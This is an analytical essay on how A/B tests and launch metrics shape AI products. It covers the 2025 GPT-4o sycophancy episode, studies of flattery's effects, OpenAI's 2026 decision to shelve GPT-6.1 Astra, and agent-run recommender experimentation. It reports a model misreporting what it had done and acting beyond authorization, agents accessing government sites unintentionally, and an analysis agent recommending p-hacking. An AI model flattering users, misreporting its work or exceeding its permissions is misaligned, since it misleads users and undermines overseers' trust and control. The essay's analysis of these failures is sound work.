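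OpenAI often tests many small training adjustments separately and then combines them into one model, so it relies on the final round of tests to catch harm that comes only from the combination.

Part of the problem may have come from the system message, the standing instructions that OpenAI adds to every conversation, rather than from training. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI changed the message late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery, then started restoring an older version of the model on Monday 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours.

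### What the New York Times added

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the update was one of several challengers. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, kept a handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tested these on users. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

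In its own account, OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure but does not mention that return visits went up. It says only that test users seemed to like the model. Both accounts may well be true, but they suggest different lessons. If OpenAI relied on votes, it could look for a better measure of what users think, but if it relied on return visits, it was using the kind of metric Facebook had used to judge the repairs to its News Feed.

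The accounts also disagree about the warning. According to OpenAI, sycophancy did not come up explicitly in the hands-on tests, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. The New York Times reported that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, so its account of the tests may cover only the testers' formal written reviews. Even so, a team that had identified the problem gave managers a much clearer reason to wait than a few people with a vague feeling did.

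The newspaper's account relies on unnamed employees, and OpenAI had a reputation to protect when it explained its own mistake. The two accounts agree on the main events: the metrics were good, some experts had doubts, and the company based its decision on the metrics.

A third difference concerns the version OpenAI restored, a late March update called GG. OpenAI wrote that its responses were more balanced, but GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI chose GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

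A rollback restores the old champion along with any faults it had, and a sycophancy test that compared HH only with GG would have missed any flattery GG already had. To detect it, OpenAI would also have needed a fixed reference, such as a 2024 version or an absolute limit on how often a model may endorse a false claim.

### Why the test could not correct the training

User approval influenced the April update both during training, when votes shaped how the model wrote, and afterwards, when votes, preferences and return visits helped decide which version to promote.

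A second check is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Many people like being agreed with, so the users in the A/B test shared the bias of those whose votes had trained the model. If training had instead fitted the model to the unusual tastes of a few people who voted often, a test on other users would probably have exposed the problem.

Suppose approval is the sum of usefulness and flattery. The champion scores 70 for usefulness and 10 for flattery, a total of 80. Training on approval produces a challenger that scores 67 for usefulness and 18 for flattery, a total of 85. The A/B test correctly measures a 5-point gain in approval. Testing ten times as many users would make the estimate more precise and the company more confident about launching the less useful model. Only a measure that flattery does not raise, such as the accuracy of the answers, could have reversed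 the decision.

The two influences can also strengthen each other, because training on votes can make the candidates differ more in flattery. In the previous section's selection model, the best of five candidates averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on the test metric. If that metric has a correlation of 0.5 with flattery, the winner averages 0.58 standard deviations above the mean in flattery. This adds 1.2 points of flattery when the candidates' standard deviation is 2 points. If engineers train some candidates heavily on votes and others lightly, the standard deviation might be 8 points, and the same test would add about 4.7 points.

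Return visits could in principle have been a more independent check, since OpenAI did not list them among its training rewards. Users tired of flattery would have come back less, but return visits rose in the test.

OpenAI's most vocal users were not a random sample, which may explain why the public ridiculed a model that people in the test liked. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so if only 1% of them disliked HH, that would be 5 million people. They could also post their conversations and compare them, which conveys far more than a vote or a return visit. The A/B test may have correctly measured what the average user preferred, and OpenAI may have withdrawn a version that would have kept winning on the company's own metric.

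Harm to a small group is even harder to find this way. After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them may have been ill before they used ChatGPT. If a new version raised the share to 0.091%, another 168,000 of the 800 million users would show such signs. Detecting that increase would take about 254,000 users in each arm, by the sample-size formula in the first section. Someone would also have to look for the signs, and in early 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

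### Do people prefer flattery, and what does it do to them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 11 AI models and tested its effects on 2,405 people in the United States. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided against the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

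In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with a model that the researchers had instructed to either support or oppose them.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
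|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like replies | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who got supportive replies with those who got critical ones. Willingness to repair meant being ready to apologise, do something to improve the situation or change one's behaviour.

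People also preferred the supportive model, so an A/B test on satisfaction or intended use would have promoted it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper that covers two of the experiments, participants rated the supportive model's replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

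Participants described the sycophantic model as fair or objective about as often as the other model. Users who can't tell that a model is flattering them won't give it a thumbs-down for flattery, so asking more users doesn't help. Whether the model's style was warm or machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. If OpenAI had toned down HH's gushing language and changed nothing else, it might have satisfied the critics without much changing the model's effect on users' judgment.

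In the live chat, the researchers told the comparison model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The test therefore compared a model that supported users with one that opposed them. The differences might have been smaller if the comparison model had been balanced. Users presumably preferred the supportive model partly because they disliked criticism.

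Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts either, so a person who had wrongly blamed themselves might have been right to feel better. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence on that point, because the forum had already judged the writer to be at fault, but the participants had no relationship of their own at stake. All three experiments also measured intentions stated immediately after one exchange, rather than behaviour. The New York Times did report that users came back to HH more often, but OpenAI has not published the size of that effect.

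Flattering replies can also beat more accurate ones on factual questions. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study of preference models, which learn to predict human ratings so that developers can use them in training. On 266 common misconceptions, the preference models often scored a well-written reply that confirmed the mistake higher than a more accurate one that contradicted the user.

A company also can't assume that people who use a chatbot more often are doing better. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 other people to use it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that ChatGPT caused these outcomes, because lonely people may use a chatbot more.

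### New launch rules and the evidence that they held

In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This could work if people grow tired of flattery, but it would help less if they come to depend on it, because a dependent user may be satisfied for years.

In its later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI went further and promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It would also treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from proxy measurements or qualitative signals and the A/B test looked good. It planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models early and comment on them directly, and promised to give its testers'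 impressions more weight.

Good user metrics could outweigh a tester's concern under the old process, but under the new one they are necessary and no longer sufficient, much as in Spotify's launch rule. Spotify's guardrails have margins and error rates, however, while OpenAI has not published how strong a qualitative signal must be to stop a launch. Some discretion is unavoidable, because the purpose is to catch problems that nobody has yet learned to measure. But that discretion also means outsiders cannot check whether the company has kept its promise.

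Georgetown Law found that, as of July 2025, OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It was still unclear who had approved the April launch and what threshold the model had to meet.

The next default model, GPT-5, is modest evidence that OpenAI had changed course. Released in August 2025, it flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users liked it less, complaining that it was cold and that they had lost a friend, but outsiders cannot tell whether average approval fell without the results of OpenAI's A/B tests.

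Commercial pressure returned in October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One of OpenAI's new goals was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The company also let customers choose a friendlier personality. A growth target gives managers a reason to favor metrics over a tester's judgment when the two conflict, but it does not prove that the company weakened its launch rules.

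### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

The strongest evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch came in September 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Astra was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than the previous model on two parts of its alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what people want.

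One problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was deception, since it was not always honest about what it had and had not done. The other was with what OpenAI calls scope authorization. The model would continue tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

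An A/B test could easily reward both kinds of fault. Suppose the champion completes 80 of 100 tasks and admits that it failed at the other 20. The challenger completes 85, admits to five failures and falsely reports the other ten as finished. Users who don't check the work would count 95 successes for the challenger and 80 for the champion, so the challenger would appear to be 15 points better when the real gain is 5. They would find out only when the missing work caused trouble, possibly long after the test.

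The persistence that made the model attractive may also have caused some of the trouble. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but some obstacles are there because the user has not given permission. If OpenAI had chosen between versions by completed tasks alone, it would probably also have favoured versions that acted without permission.

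OpenAI gave behaviour much more weight than it had in April 2025. It had tests for the relevant faults, and when the model failed them, OpenAI gave up a more capable product. The company now runs these checks early. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, places alignment testing in the stage before public release, when only the company's own staff use a model.

The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI is keeping the most demanding part of its 2025 promise, which was to block a launch on qualitative signals even when the A/B test looks good. GPT-6.1 Astra failed measured tests, and none of the reports mentions a successful A/B test that OpenAI overruled. OpenAI may have blocked such a launch privately, since a company doesn't need to announce dropping a version nobody was expecting.

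Outside pressure probably also made the decision easier. The decision followed a summer of reports about AI agents misbehaving across the industry, and became public the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had accessed American and Australian government websites in unintended ways, although IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) notes that the reports did not tie those incidents to GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI would find it harder to withdraw a popular chatbot that is slightly too agreeable.

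### Retention as a goal for assistants

In September 2025 OpenAI bought Statsig, a company that makes software for A/B tests, and made Statsig's founder chief technology officer of its applications business. The purchase added to a worry that companies will gradually shape their assistants to retain users, even if nobody trains a model for that purpose.

The argument starts from how often developers change a chat product's model, standing instructions and surrounding features. Even a one-line instruction meant for rare cases can affect every answer. Each update therefore changes some behaviour by accident, and a company that launches only updates that keep retention up will tend to keep the accidental changes that hold people's attention.

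Making an assistant more helpful can raise retention, but it is difficult. An assistant could raise retention more easily by agreeing with its users, adding a question to the end of a complete answer, or guessing when it lacks the answer. It could also encourage emotional attachment, or recommend a paid upgrade when a competitor offers the same feature free.

One objection is that launch decisions influence a model much less than training does. Choosing between two versions conveys at most one bit of information, so a hundred choices a year convey at most a hundred bits, while training can use vast numbers of scored replies. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, HH's flattery came mainly from its training. The objection is less reassuring when engineers use live test results to decide what to train next, because user approval then affects which versions are built as well as which one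 is launched.

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the New York Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help people thrive and reach their goals, and that it also watches whether they return, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." Return visits are a reasonable sign of usefulness in many cases. A programmer who gets bad code from an assistant will probably try another one, and a product that nobody returns to is unlikely to be helping many people.

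The number of daily visits is a much worse guide to the quality of personal advice. Suppose someone has quarrelled with a friend. One assistant helps them see the friend's side and write an apology, and they don't need to discuss it again. Another assures them that they did nothing wrong, and the quarrel continues while they come back every evening for a week to complain. The second assistant gets seven times as many daily visits as the first.

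OpenAI could partly separate these cases by measuring, as well as retention, how often each new version endorses a harmful plan, prolongs a finished conversation or discourages someone from seeking help elsewhere before it launches that version. If retention rose but these behaviours did not become more common, the gain would more likely have come from better help. OpenAI could also ask users a month later whether the advice had worked out. But people the assistant had persuaded they were right might still say yes, and the survey would not include their friends.

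## AI agents propose, test and help promote models, 2026

At OpenAI, people decided which versions of GPT-4o to test and which one to launch. Several companies that run recommendation systems now leave part of this work to AI agents. These agents are language models that can operate other programs, so they can write code, start a training run and read the results of an A/B test.

Three detailed accounts come from the teams that built such systems. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe one at YouTube. Lao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentX*, describe another at the Chinese video app Kuaishou. *AutoLR* covers a system of the same name at the Chinese games company NetEase, which uses it to rank posts and videos in DASHEN, an app for players. The three companies divide the decisions differently:

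| Stage | YouTube | AgentX | AutoLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Person | Person | Person |
| Proposing a change | Agent | Agent, then a person approves | Agents, within limits set by fixed code |
| Writing the code | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Checks before a live test | Fixed code scores it, agent ranks it | Fixed code checks that it runs | Fixed code scores it and decides whether to keep it |
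| Starting a live test | Agent | Person creates it, agent sets it up | Person |
| Judging the live test | Agent, then a person | Agent, with a person for exceptions | Person |
| Full rollout | Person | Person | Person |

### From an idea to a live test

Wang and colleagues treat the improvement of YouTube's recommendations as a problem with two levels. At the lower level, an ordinary training program fits the ranking model to stored data. The agents work at the upper level, on the settings that the program uses, written Φ. These include the model's structure, the training method and the definition of a good result. Training finds

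θ*(Φ) = the model weights with the smallest error on stored data, given Φ,

and the agents look for the Φ that makes M(θ*(Φ)) as large as possible, where M stands for the live business metrics. Each live measurement takes days or weeks, so YouTube can't try every Φ on its users.

An offline agent does the first screening. Every five minutes, it proposes changes, starts training runs or scores finished models, working from a journal of past experiments. Once a day, an online agent ranks the candidates in the journal, tests the best ones on live traffic, and stops testing any that have dropped out of the top group. People supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics.

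The online agent's guardrails are a line in its prompt, the written instructions it receives, such as an instruction to keep a certain metric from rising by more than 1%. This is a weaker safeguard than a check in code because a language model can fail to follow an instruction, which makes human review of the results especially important.

Kuaishou's AgentX involves people earlier. One agent searches past experiments and proposes ideas, and a person approves, revises, defers or rejects the ones that pass automatic checks. A second agent writes the code, with every new feature off by default. A separate launch agent sets up the live test, but it can't create an A/B test and has to stop and ask a person for one. Another agent reads the results and returns KEEP, EXTEND or DISCARD. A change gets a KEEP only if it produces a statistically significant gain above a minimum size without unacceptable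 damage to other parts of the business.

In three weeks, three copies of AgentX produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 reached a live test and 10 did well enough to launch. Among the 268 rejected ideas, 65% needed a setting that another experiment was already using, and 14.5% needed data that Kuaishou's systems did not supply. Only about three ideas (1.2%) were rejected mainly because they were weak or threatened a guardrail. The true number of weak ideas was probably higher, because Lao and colleagues gave each rejection a single reason and looked for conflicts first.

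NetEase gives its agents the least authority. Several agents with different specialities propose changes without seeing one another's ideas, then discuss the proposals and look for faults. Fixed code filters out ineligible proposals, trains the model, and keeps or rejects each change based on its scores, all on stored data. Engineers then choose which candidates enter an A/B test, and the rollout is decided at a meeting called Launch Review.

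### Rewriting the reward

YouTube also lets its agents change the ranking model's reward, the formula that scores recommendations during training. This gives them much more power than tuning the model does, because the reward determines which recommendations count as good.

Engineers can compare two training methods by their error on stored data, but they can't compare two rewards this way. Clicks are easier to predict than a mixture of clicks and satisfaction, so a clicks-only reward would produce a smaller error without being better. The agent instead searches user logs for behaviour that predicts engagement, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, and builds a new reward from what it finds. It then measures how well the resulting model's scores match a desirable behaviour, such as watching a video for a long time.

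That check limits what the agent can discover. Suppose the logs contained signs that people regretted some long sessions, and the agent wrote a reward that penalised those sessions. The new model would give some videos with long watch times lower scores. Its scores would then match watch time less closely, so it might never reach a live test.

One of the agent's rewards went live. The agent multiplied the old formula, which had the form (A + B) × C, by a new factor that depends on whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. Wang and colleagues don't define active engagement. If it includes commenting, the new reward could favour videos that start arguments, as Facebook's points for comments did.

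The agent also tuned four numbers in the reward using live results alone. Within two weeks, it found values that improved both the page and YouTube as a whole, which engineers had failed to do in several months. But when the same live metrics are used to set the reward and choose the winner, the A/B test can't correct a bias in the training. OpenAI's flattering update had the same problem because user approval was used in both training and testing.

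### The gains

Wang and colleagues report these results for YouTube's watch page, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Change | YouTube as a whole | Watch page |
|---|---|---|
| New training method | +0.06% (+0.03 to +0.09) | +0.12% (+0.05 to +0.19) |
| New model structure | +0.06% (+0.02 to +0.11) | +0.14% (+0.08 to +0.21) |
| Refinement of that structure | −0.02% (−0.05 to +0.01) | +0.12% (+0.05 to +0.19) |
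| New factor in the reward | +0.05% (+0.02 to +0.08) | +0.17% (+0.13 to +0.22) |
| Tuned numbers in the reward | +0.05% (+0.01 to +0.08) | +0.21% (+0.13 to +0.29) |

The gains are small, as most gains on a mature product are. On the YouTube-wide metric, the agents' improvements beat, on average, 64% of the launches that engineers had made by hand in the previous six months. On the page's own metric, they beat 73%. The refined structure helped the page but produced no detectable gain across YouTube, so it may have drawn viewers from other parts of the site.

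The system runs about 100 experiments a week and needs no engineering time per experiment. The team ran 1 to 10 a week by hand, and each took an engineer 1 to 10 hours. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months. In a separate comparison, a larger Gemini model found much better settings than a smaller one, so systems like this will probably improve as language models do.

At Kuaishou, eight of the ten launchable changes raised the time people spent in the app by a combined 0.561%. The other two brought in more than 100 million yuan a year. Engineers' ideas were nearly twice as likely to launch as AgentX's (5.1% against 2.7%), but each copy of AgentX ran 12 tests at a time, compared with 1.5 for an engineer.

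Some of the ten wins were probably luck. If 90 of the 100 live tests had no real effect, and Kuaishou used the 5% significance level, about two of the 90 would have looked significantly better by chance. Requiring a minimum effect size would remove some of these false wins. The winner's curse also makes the 0.561% too high if it is the sum of separate test results.

AutoLR completed 1,586 evaluations on stored data, and nine Launch Reviews recorded gains in live tests. In eight of them, the time people spent on content rose by 1.0% to 1.7%. The developers give no confidence intervals and do not say how many candidates engineers tested to get these nine, so outsiders can't judge how much of the gain was luck.

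### Guardrails that a gain can buy off

Kuaishou's AgentX combines several business objectives into a single exchange score, so a change can launch even if one guardrail metric falls. Severe damage blocks the launch, and a person reviews moderate damage. If the benefit is large enough, the change can still launch as an exception.

Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, give an explicit formula for such a trade in another Kuaishou system. Leaving out the weights on individual metrics, it is

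utility = gains on core metrics − λ × losses on guardrail metrics.

The system compares test results by subtracting λ times any guardrail loss from the gain in sales. Suppose one version of a shopping feed raises sales by 3% but lowers customer retention, a guardrail, by 1%, while another raises sales by 0.8% and harms nothing. If λ is 2, the first version scores 1 and beats the second, which scores 0.8. If λ is 3, the first scores zero and loses. The choice of λ therefore determines how much harm a gain in sales can outweigh. When the system selects a strategy to test, however, it treats guardrails as hard limits. In the live test that Jiang and colleagues report, sales through the shopping cart rose by 4.8% and every guardrail improved.

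AutoLR's guardrails have no price. A candidate is eligible only if, for every protected metric,

loss compared with the current baseline ≤ the limit for that metric.

With a 0.5% limit on retention, the first version of the feed would fail even if it raised sales by 30%.

Spotify's calculations showed that a company that uses many hard guardrails will block some good launches by chance. Weighing a fall in one metric against gains in others reduces this problem, because a random fall in one metric can't block a launch alone.

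But a very large gain can be a sign that something is wrong. The bug that filled Bing's results with bad links raised revenue by more than 30%, so it would have been a strong candidate for an exception. AgentX would rely on the human reviewer to notice the fault. It is also hard to set a price on something like safety, because nobody knows what an extra unit of harm costs.

Hard limits also have a weakness, because the baseline they are measured against changes. AutoLR replaced its baseline about 30 times in one of its two feeds. If each change built on the last and lost 0.1% of a protected metric, the most a 0.1% limit allows, the total loss would be about 3%. Measuring against a fixed reference would prevent this, as it would for the grocer's checkout.

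AutoLR's guardrails blocked some candidates with good main scores. Detailed guardrail data survive for only part of one feed's archive, so the records don't show how well the guardrails worked overall.

### The KEEP ratchet

When AutoLR keeps a change, the new code becomes the baseline for every later experiment. If the change won by luck, the error affects all of those comparisons. The developers call this the KEEP ratchet, because recorded scores can keep rising without any real progress.

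Suppose the baseline has a true score of 70.00, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The system keeps any candidate that scores at least 0.10 above the recorded baseline.

| Candidate | True score | Measured score | Recorded baseline | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, slightly worse than the original | 69.98 | 70.12 | 70.00 | Keep |
| B, slightly worse than A | 69.96 | 70.23 | 70.12 | Keep |
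| C, clearly better than B | 70.11 | 70.11 | 70.23 | Discard |

After two promotions, the recorded score has risen by 0.23 while the true score has fallen by 0.04. The system then rejects C, which is truly 0.15 better than B, because luck had inflated B's recorded score.

In this example, about one in six useless candidates would pass the first comparison. After A's lucky score raises the threshold, only about one in 70 would pass. Remeasuring the baseline each time would avoid the inflated threshold, but about one in six useless candidates would continue to pass.

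A ratchet was possible at NetEase because a candidate could become the baseline after a single run. AutoLR could raise the threshold when scores varied a lot between identical runs, but this feature was off in the configuration the developers audited.

The developers couldn't recover the threshold for every past experiment, so they used 0.001 for all of them. The middle half of the candidates' scores spanned about 0.0012, so the threshold was no larger than ordinary differences between candidates. In one feed 4.7% of candidates passed it, and in the other 8.5% did.

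Those rates are lower than the roughly 13 or 14% that would pass by chance if the score differences were normally distributed around zero with the same spread. The typical candidate may have made the model slightly worse, or lucky promotions may already have inflated the baselines. The archive can't settle this because differences between candidates mix real effects with noise, and NetEase did not repeat enough runs to separate them. The paper shows that false progress could build up but doesn't estimate how much did.

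The developers recommend repeating a promising run under the same conditions before changing the baseline. In the example above, a useless candidate's chance of passing would fall from about 16% to 2.5% if it had to pass the first comparison twice. They also suggest that the system promote nothing when it has no estimate of the noise. The system could hold a promising candidate in a separate category called PACK, which saves the code without changing the baseline. The developers have not tested these remedies.

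In *RecHarness*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Kuaishou in which any ordinary change that improves the validation score, however slightly, becomes the new baseline. This may make the system more likely to adopt changes that scored better by chance. They evaluate the final model once on data not used in the search, which shows whether the improvement was real but can't undo mistaken changes adopted along the way.

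AgentX has a stricter rule for research on new model structures. Before a run, an agent must state how the change is supposed to work and what should appear in the training logs if it does. This check can catch a chance gain that a simple threshold would accept. One new component improved a measure of ranking accuracy by 0.0003, but the logs showed that it was almost inactive, so the system did not count the gain. After a one-line repair, the component worked as intended and the improvement was 0.0022.

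At NetEase, the ratchet mostly wastes experiments, because candidates must still pass an A/B test and a Launch Review. It would be more dangerous in a system that promoted models without either.

### Meta's agents and the search for a win

Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026), a blog post from March, describes an agent that improves models for ranking advertisements. An engineer approves its plan and computing budget, the agent runs experiments for days or weeks, and people give final approval. Meta reports that three engineers used it to propose improvements to eight models, work that previously took two engineers per model. It also reports that the agent "doubled average model accuracy" across six models. The post does not define accuracy, and the doubling may refer to the size of the improvements.

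In September, *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) described a related Meta system with a human checkpoint after each stage. The researchers judged the system by scores on stored data. The agent sometimes promoted a candidate after one training run, even though scores varied enough between runs to need a repeat. Meta now repeats such runs automatically, which has greatly reduced the problem. NetEase's developers recommend a similar remedy.

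An agent can also help people fool themselves. Meta's ABTest Agent retrieves and checks experiment results but leaves the launch decision to the team. Fixed code calculates every number in its results, so the language model can't invent a gain. But in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) found that in several sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, which means searching the data for a comparison that happens to be statistically significant. For example, it suggested leaving out days with unfavourable results. One user asked it whether the new version won in any seven-day period.

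Analysts could always do this, but it used to take them hours. If a team checks ten metrics separately in each of four weeks, a challenger that is no better than the current model has about a 64% chance of looking significantly better in at least one of the 40 comparisons, assuming they are independent. Choosing the challenger on that basis would be a mistake even if every number were correct. Meta now audits completed sessions for such searches. Daley and colleagues argue that engineers may look anywhere when looking for a bug, but should base a launch decision on metrics and a test length chosen in advance.

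Most of the other systems published in 2026 also keep people involved. *AURA* (2026) describes agents with read-only access to production data and a named person responsible for every change that ships. *NOVA* (2026) adds automatic checks that reject faulty model designs before training, and its chosen design raised sales in a live test. *RecSys Factory* (2026) warns that some of its reported gains, which reached 45% in certain groups of users, came without confidence intervals for each group or a correction for testing many groups.

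### Do A/B results measure real value?

Lao and colleagues write that online A/B results are the signal "most aligned with real value and least susceptible to noise", compared with scores on stored data. One of their own studies supports the claim about real value. AgentX combined ideas from recent papers into new models, and 104 of these beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's production model on public data. Kuaishou tried 22 models in live tests, but only five helped, and two were good enough to launch. Relying on the public data would have meant launching many models that did nothing for the business.

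The claim about noise is weaker, because Konishi and Ushiku found that an A/B test can rank two similar models less reliably than stored records can. Elsewhere in the paper, Lao and colleagues describe online data as noisy, delayed and sometimes incomplete.

Whether a winning version provides real value depends on the metric. AgentX's main result is more time in the app, which could come from videos that people are glad they watched or from videos that kept them up too late. An A/B test measures the extra minutes accurately in either case. AutoLR's three published live metrics are the share of users who view content, the time they spend on it and the number of views. All three measure how much people consume. YouTube's agents can use survey responses when they design a reward, which may capture some of what viewing time misses, but Wang and colleagues do not name the business metrics used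 to choose the winning version.

Lao and colleagues leave out even more about Kuaishou's advertising work. In one project, a separate agent studied people's behaviour and profiles to infer which advertisements might interest them. For example, it concluded that a professional driver who had searched for vehicle prices wanted to see more car advertisements. AgentX turned that agent's suggestions into a change that raised revenue from a large group of users by 4.7%. Lao and colleagues report no other result for this test, so readers can't tell whether the users found the advertisements helpful or intrusive.

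AgentX does sometimes look beyond its main metric. In one experiment, it gave a higher rank to videos that people shared, saved or replayed. The formula was

score = base score × (1 + β × P),

where P measures those actions. Watch time rose by 0.021%, but the number of active devices fell by 0.023%, and people aged 18 to 30 used the app slightly less. Several measures of variety also fell a little. The evaluation agent concluded that the change was too crude, because low-quality viral videos get shared too.

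AgentX then replaced P with max(P − τ, 0), so that only videos with P above a threshold τ got a boost. It also adjusted the boost to how active each user was and based the rest of the score on watch time. In the second test, watch time rose by 0.071%, and the guardrail metrics for user experience were stable. Automated analysis has a real advantage here, because an engineer reading a dozen tests might have missed the small declines in the first one. But Lao and colleagues give no figures from the second test for variety or for young adults, and both the warning and the repair relied on metrics that Kuaishou already had.

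None of the three main papers reports a study of harm outside the metrics the company already tracked. YouTube could run a simple study with existing technology by keeping a holdout group on the ranking model from before the agents started. After six months, it could ask that group and a sample of other users about their sleep, their mood and how much of their viewing they regretted.

### Ten promotions in three weeks

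An agent that tests more candidates selects more strongly on the business metric, and therefore on any unmeasured property correlated with it. If YouTube promoted the best candidate each week, that candidate would average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on the metric when chosen from 5, and 2.51 when chosen from 100. If an unmeasured property had a correlation of −0.2 with the metric, the expected loss in that property per promotion would roughly double, from 0.23 to 0.50 standard deviations.

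Faster promotion has a larger effect. AgentX found 10 launchable changes in 100 live tests, so each was roughly the best of ten, which averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If Kuaishou launched all ten, the same correlation would give an expected loss of 10 × 1.54 × 0.2, or about 3.1 standard deviations, in three weeks. Noise in the tests would make the true loss smaller. At the manual rate Lao and colleagues give, three engineers would need about 42 weeks to find ten such changes. The total loss might be similar, but the company would have most of a year to notice complaints and revise its metrics. If AgentX kept up its pace, it would make roughly 170 promotions between yearly reviews of the evaluation criterion.

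Nobody has measured the correlation for these systems, and it could be positive. If better recommendations also improve people's lives, agents will deliver both sooner. The correlation could differ by type of change. A new training method that makes the model more accurate seems less likely to cause hidden harm than a new reward, which can shift recommendations towards a different kind of video. New rewards can also make candidates differ more in their unmeasured properties, as training on users' votes can.

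More candidates also have to share the same users. Companies can run many tests on the same people at once if the tests don't interfere, but most of AgentX's rejected ideas failed because of conflicts with other experiments. If a company makes room by giving each test fewer users, more of the winners will have won by luck.

Agents work fast enough that they could also look for harm. The agent that proposes 100 changes a week could also read a sample of the recommended videos under each one, or search old experiments for launches that raised watch time but lowered satisfaction in surveys. Developers have so far put more effort into finding gains, and some want to reduce human involvement further. *CORAL* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly adjusts a live recommender under human supervision, and names stronger automatic guardrails as a natural next step toward less supervision. Such guardrails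 can take over the checking of known metrics, but they can't replace a supervisor who notices a problem that no metric covers.
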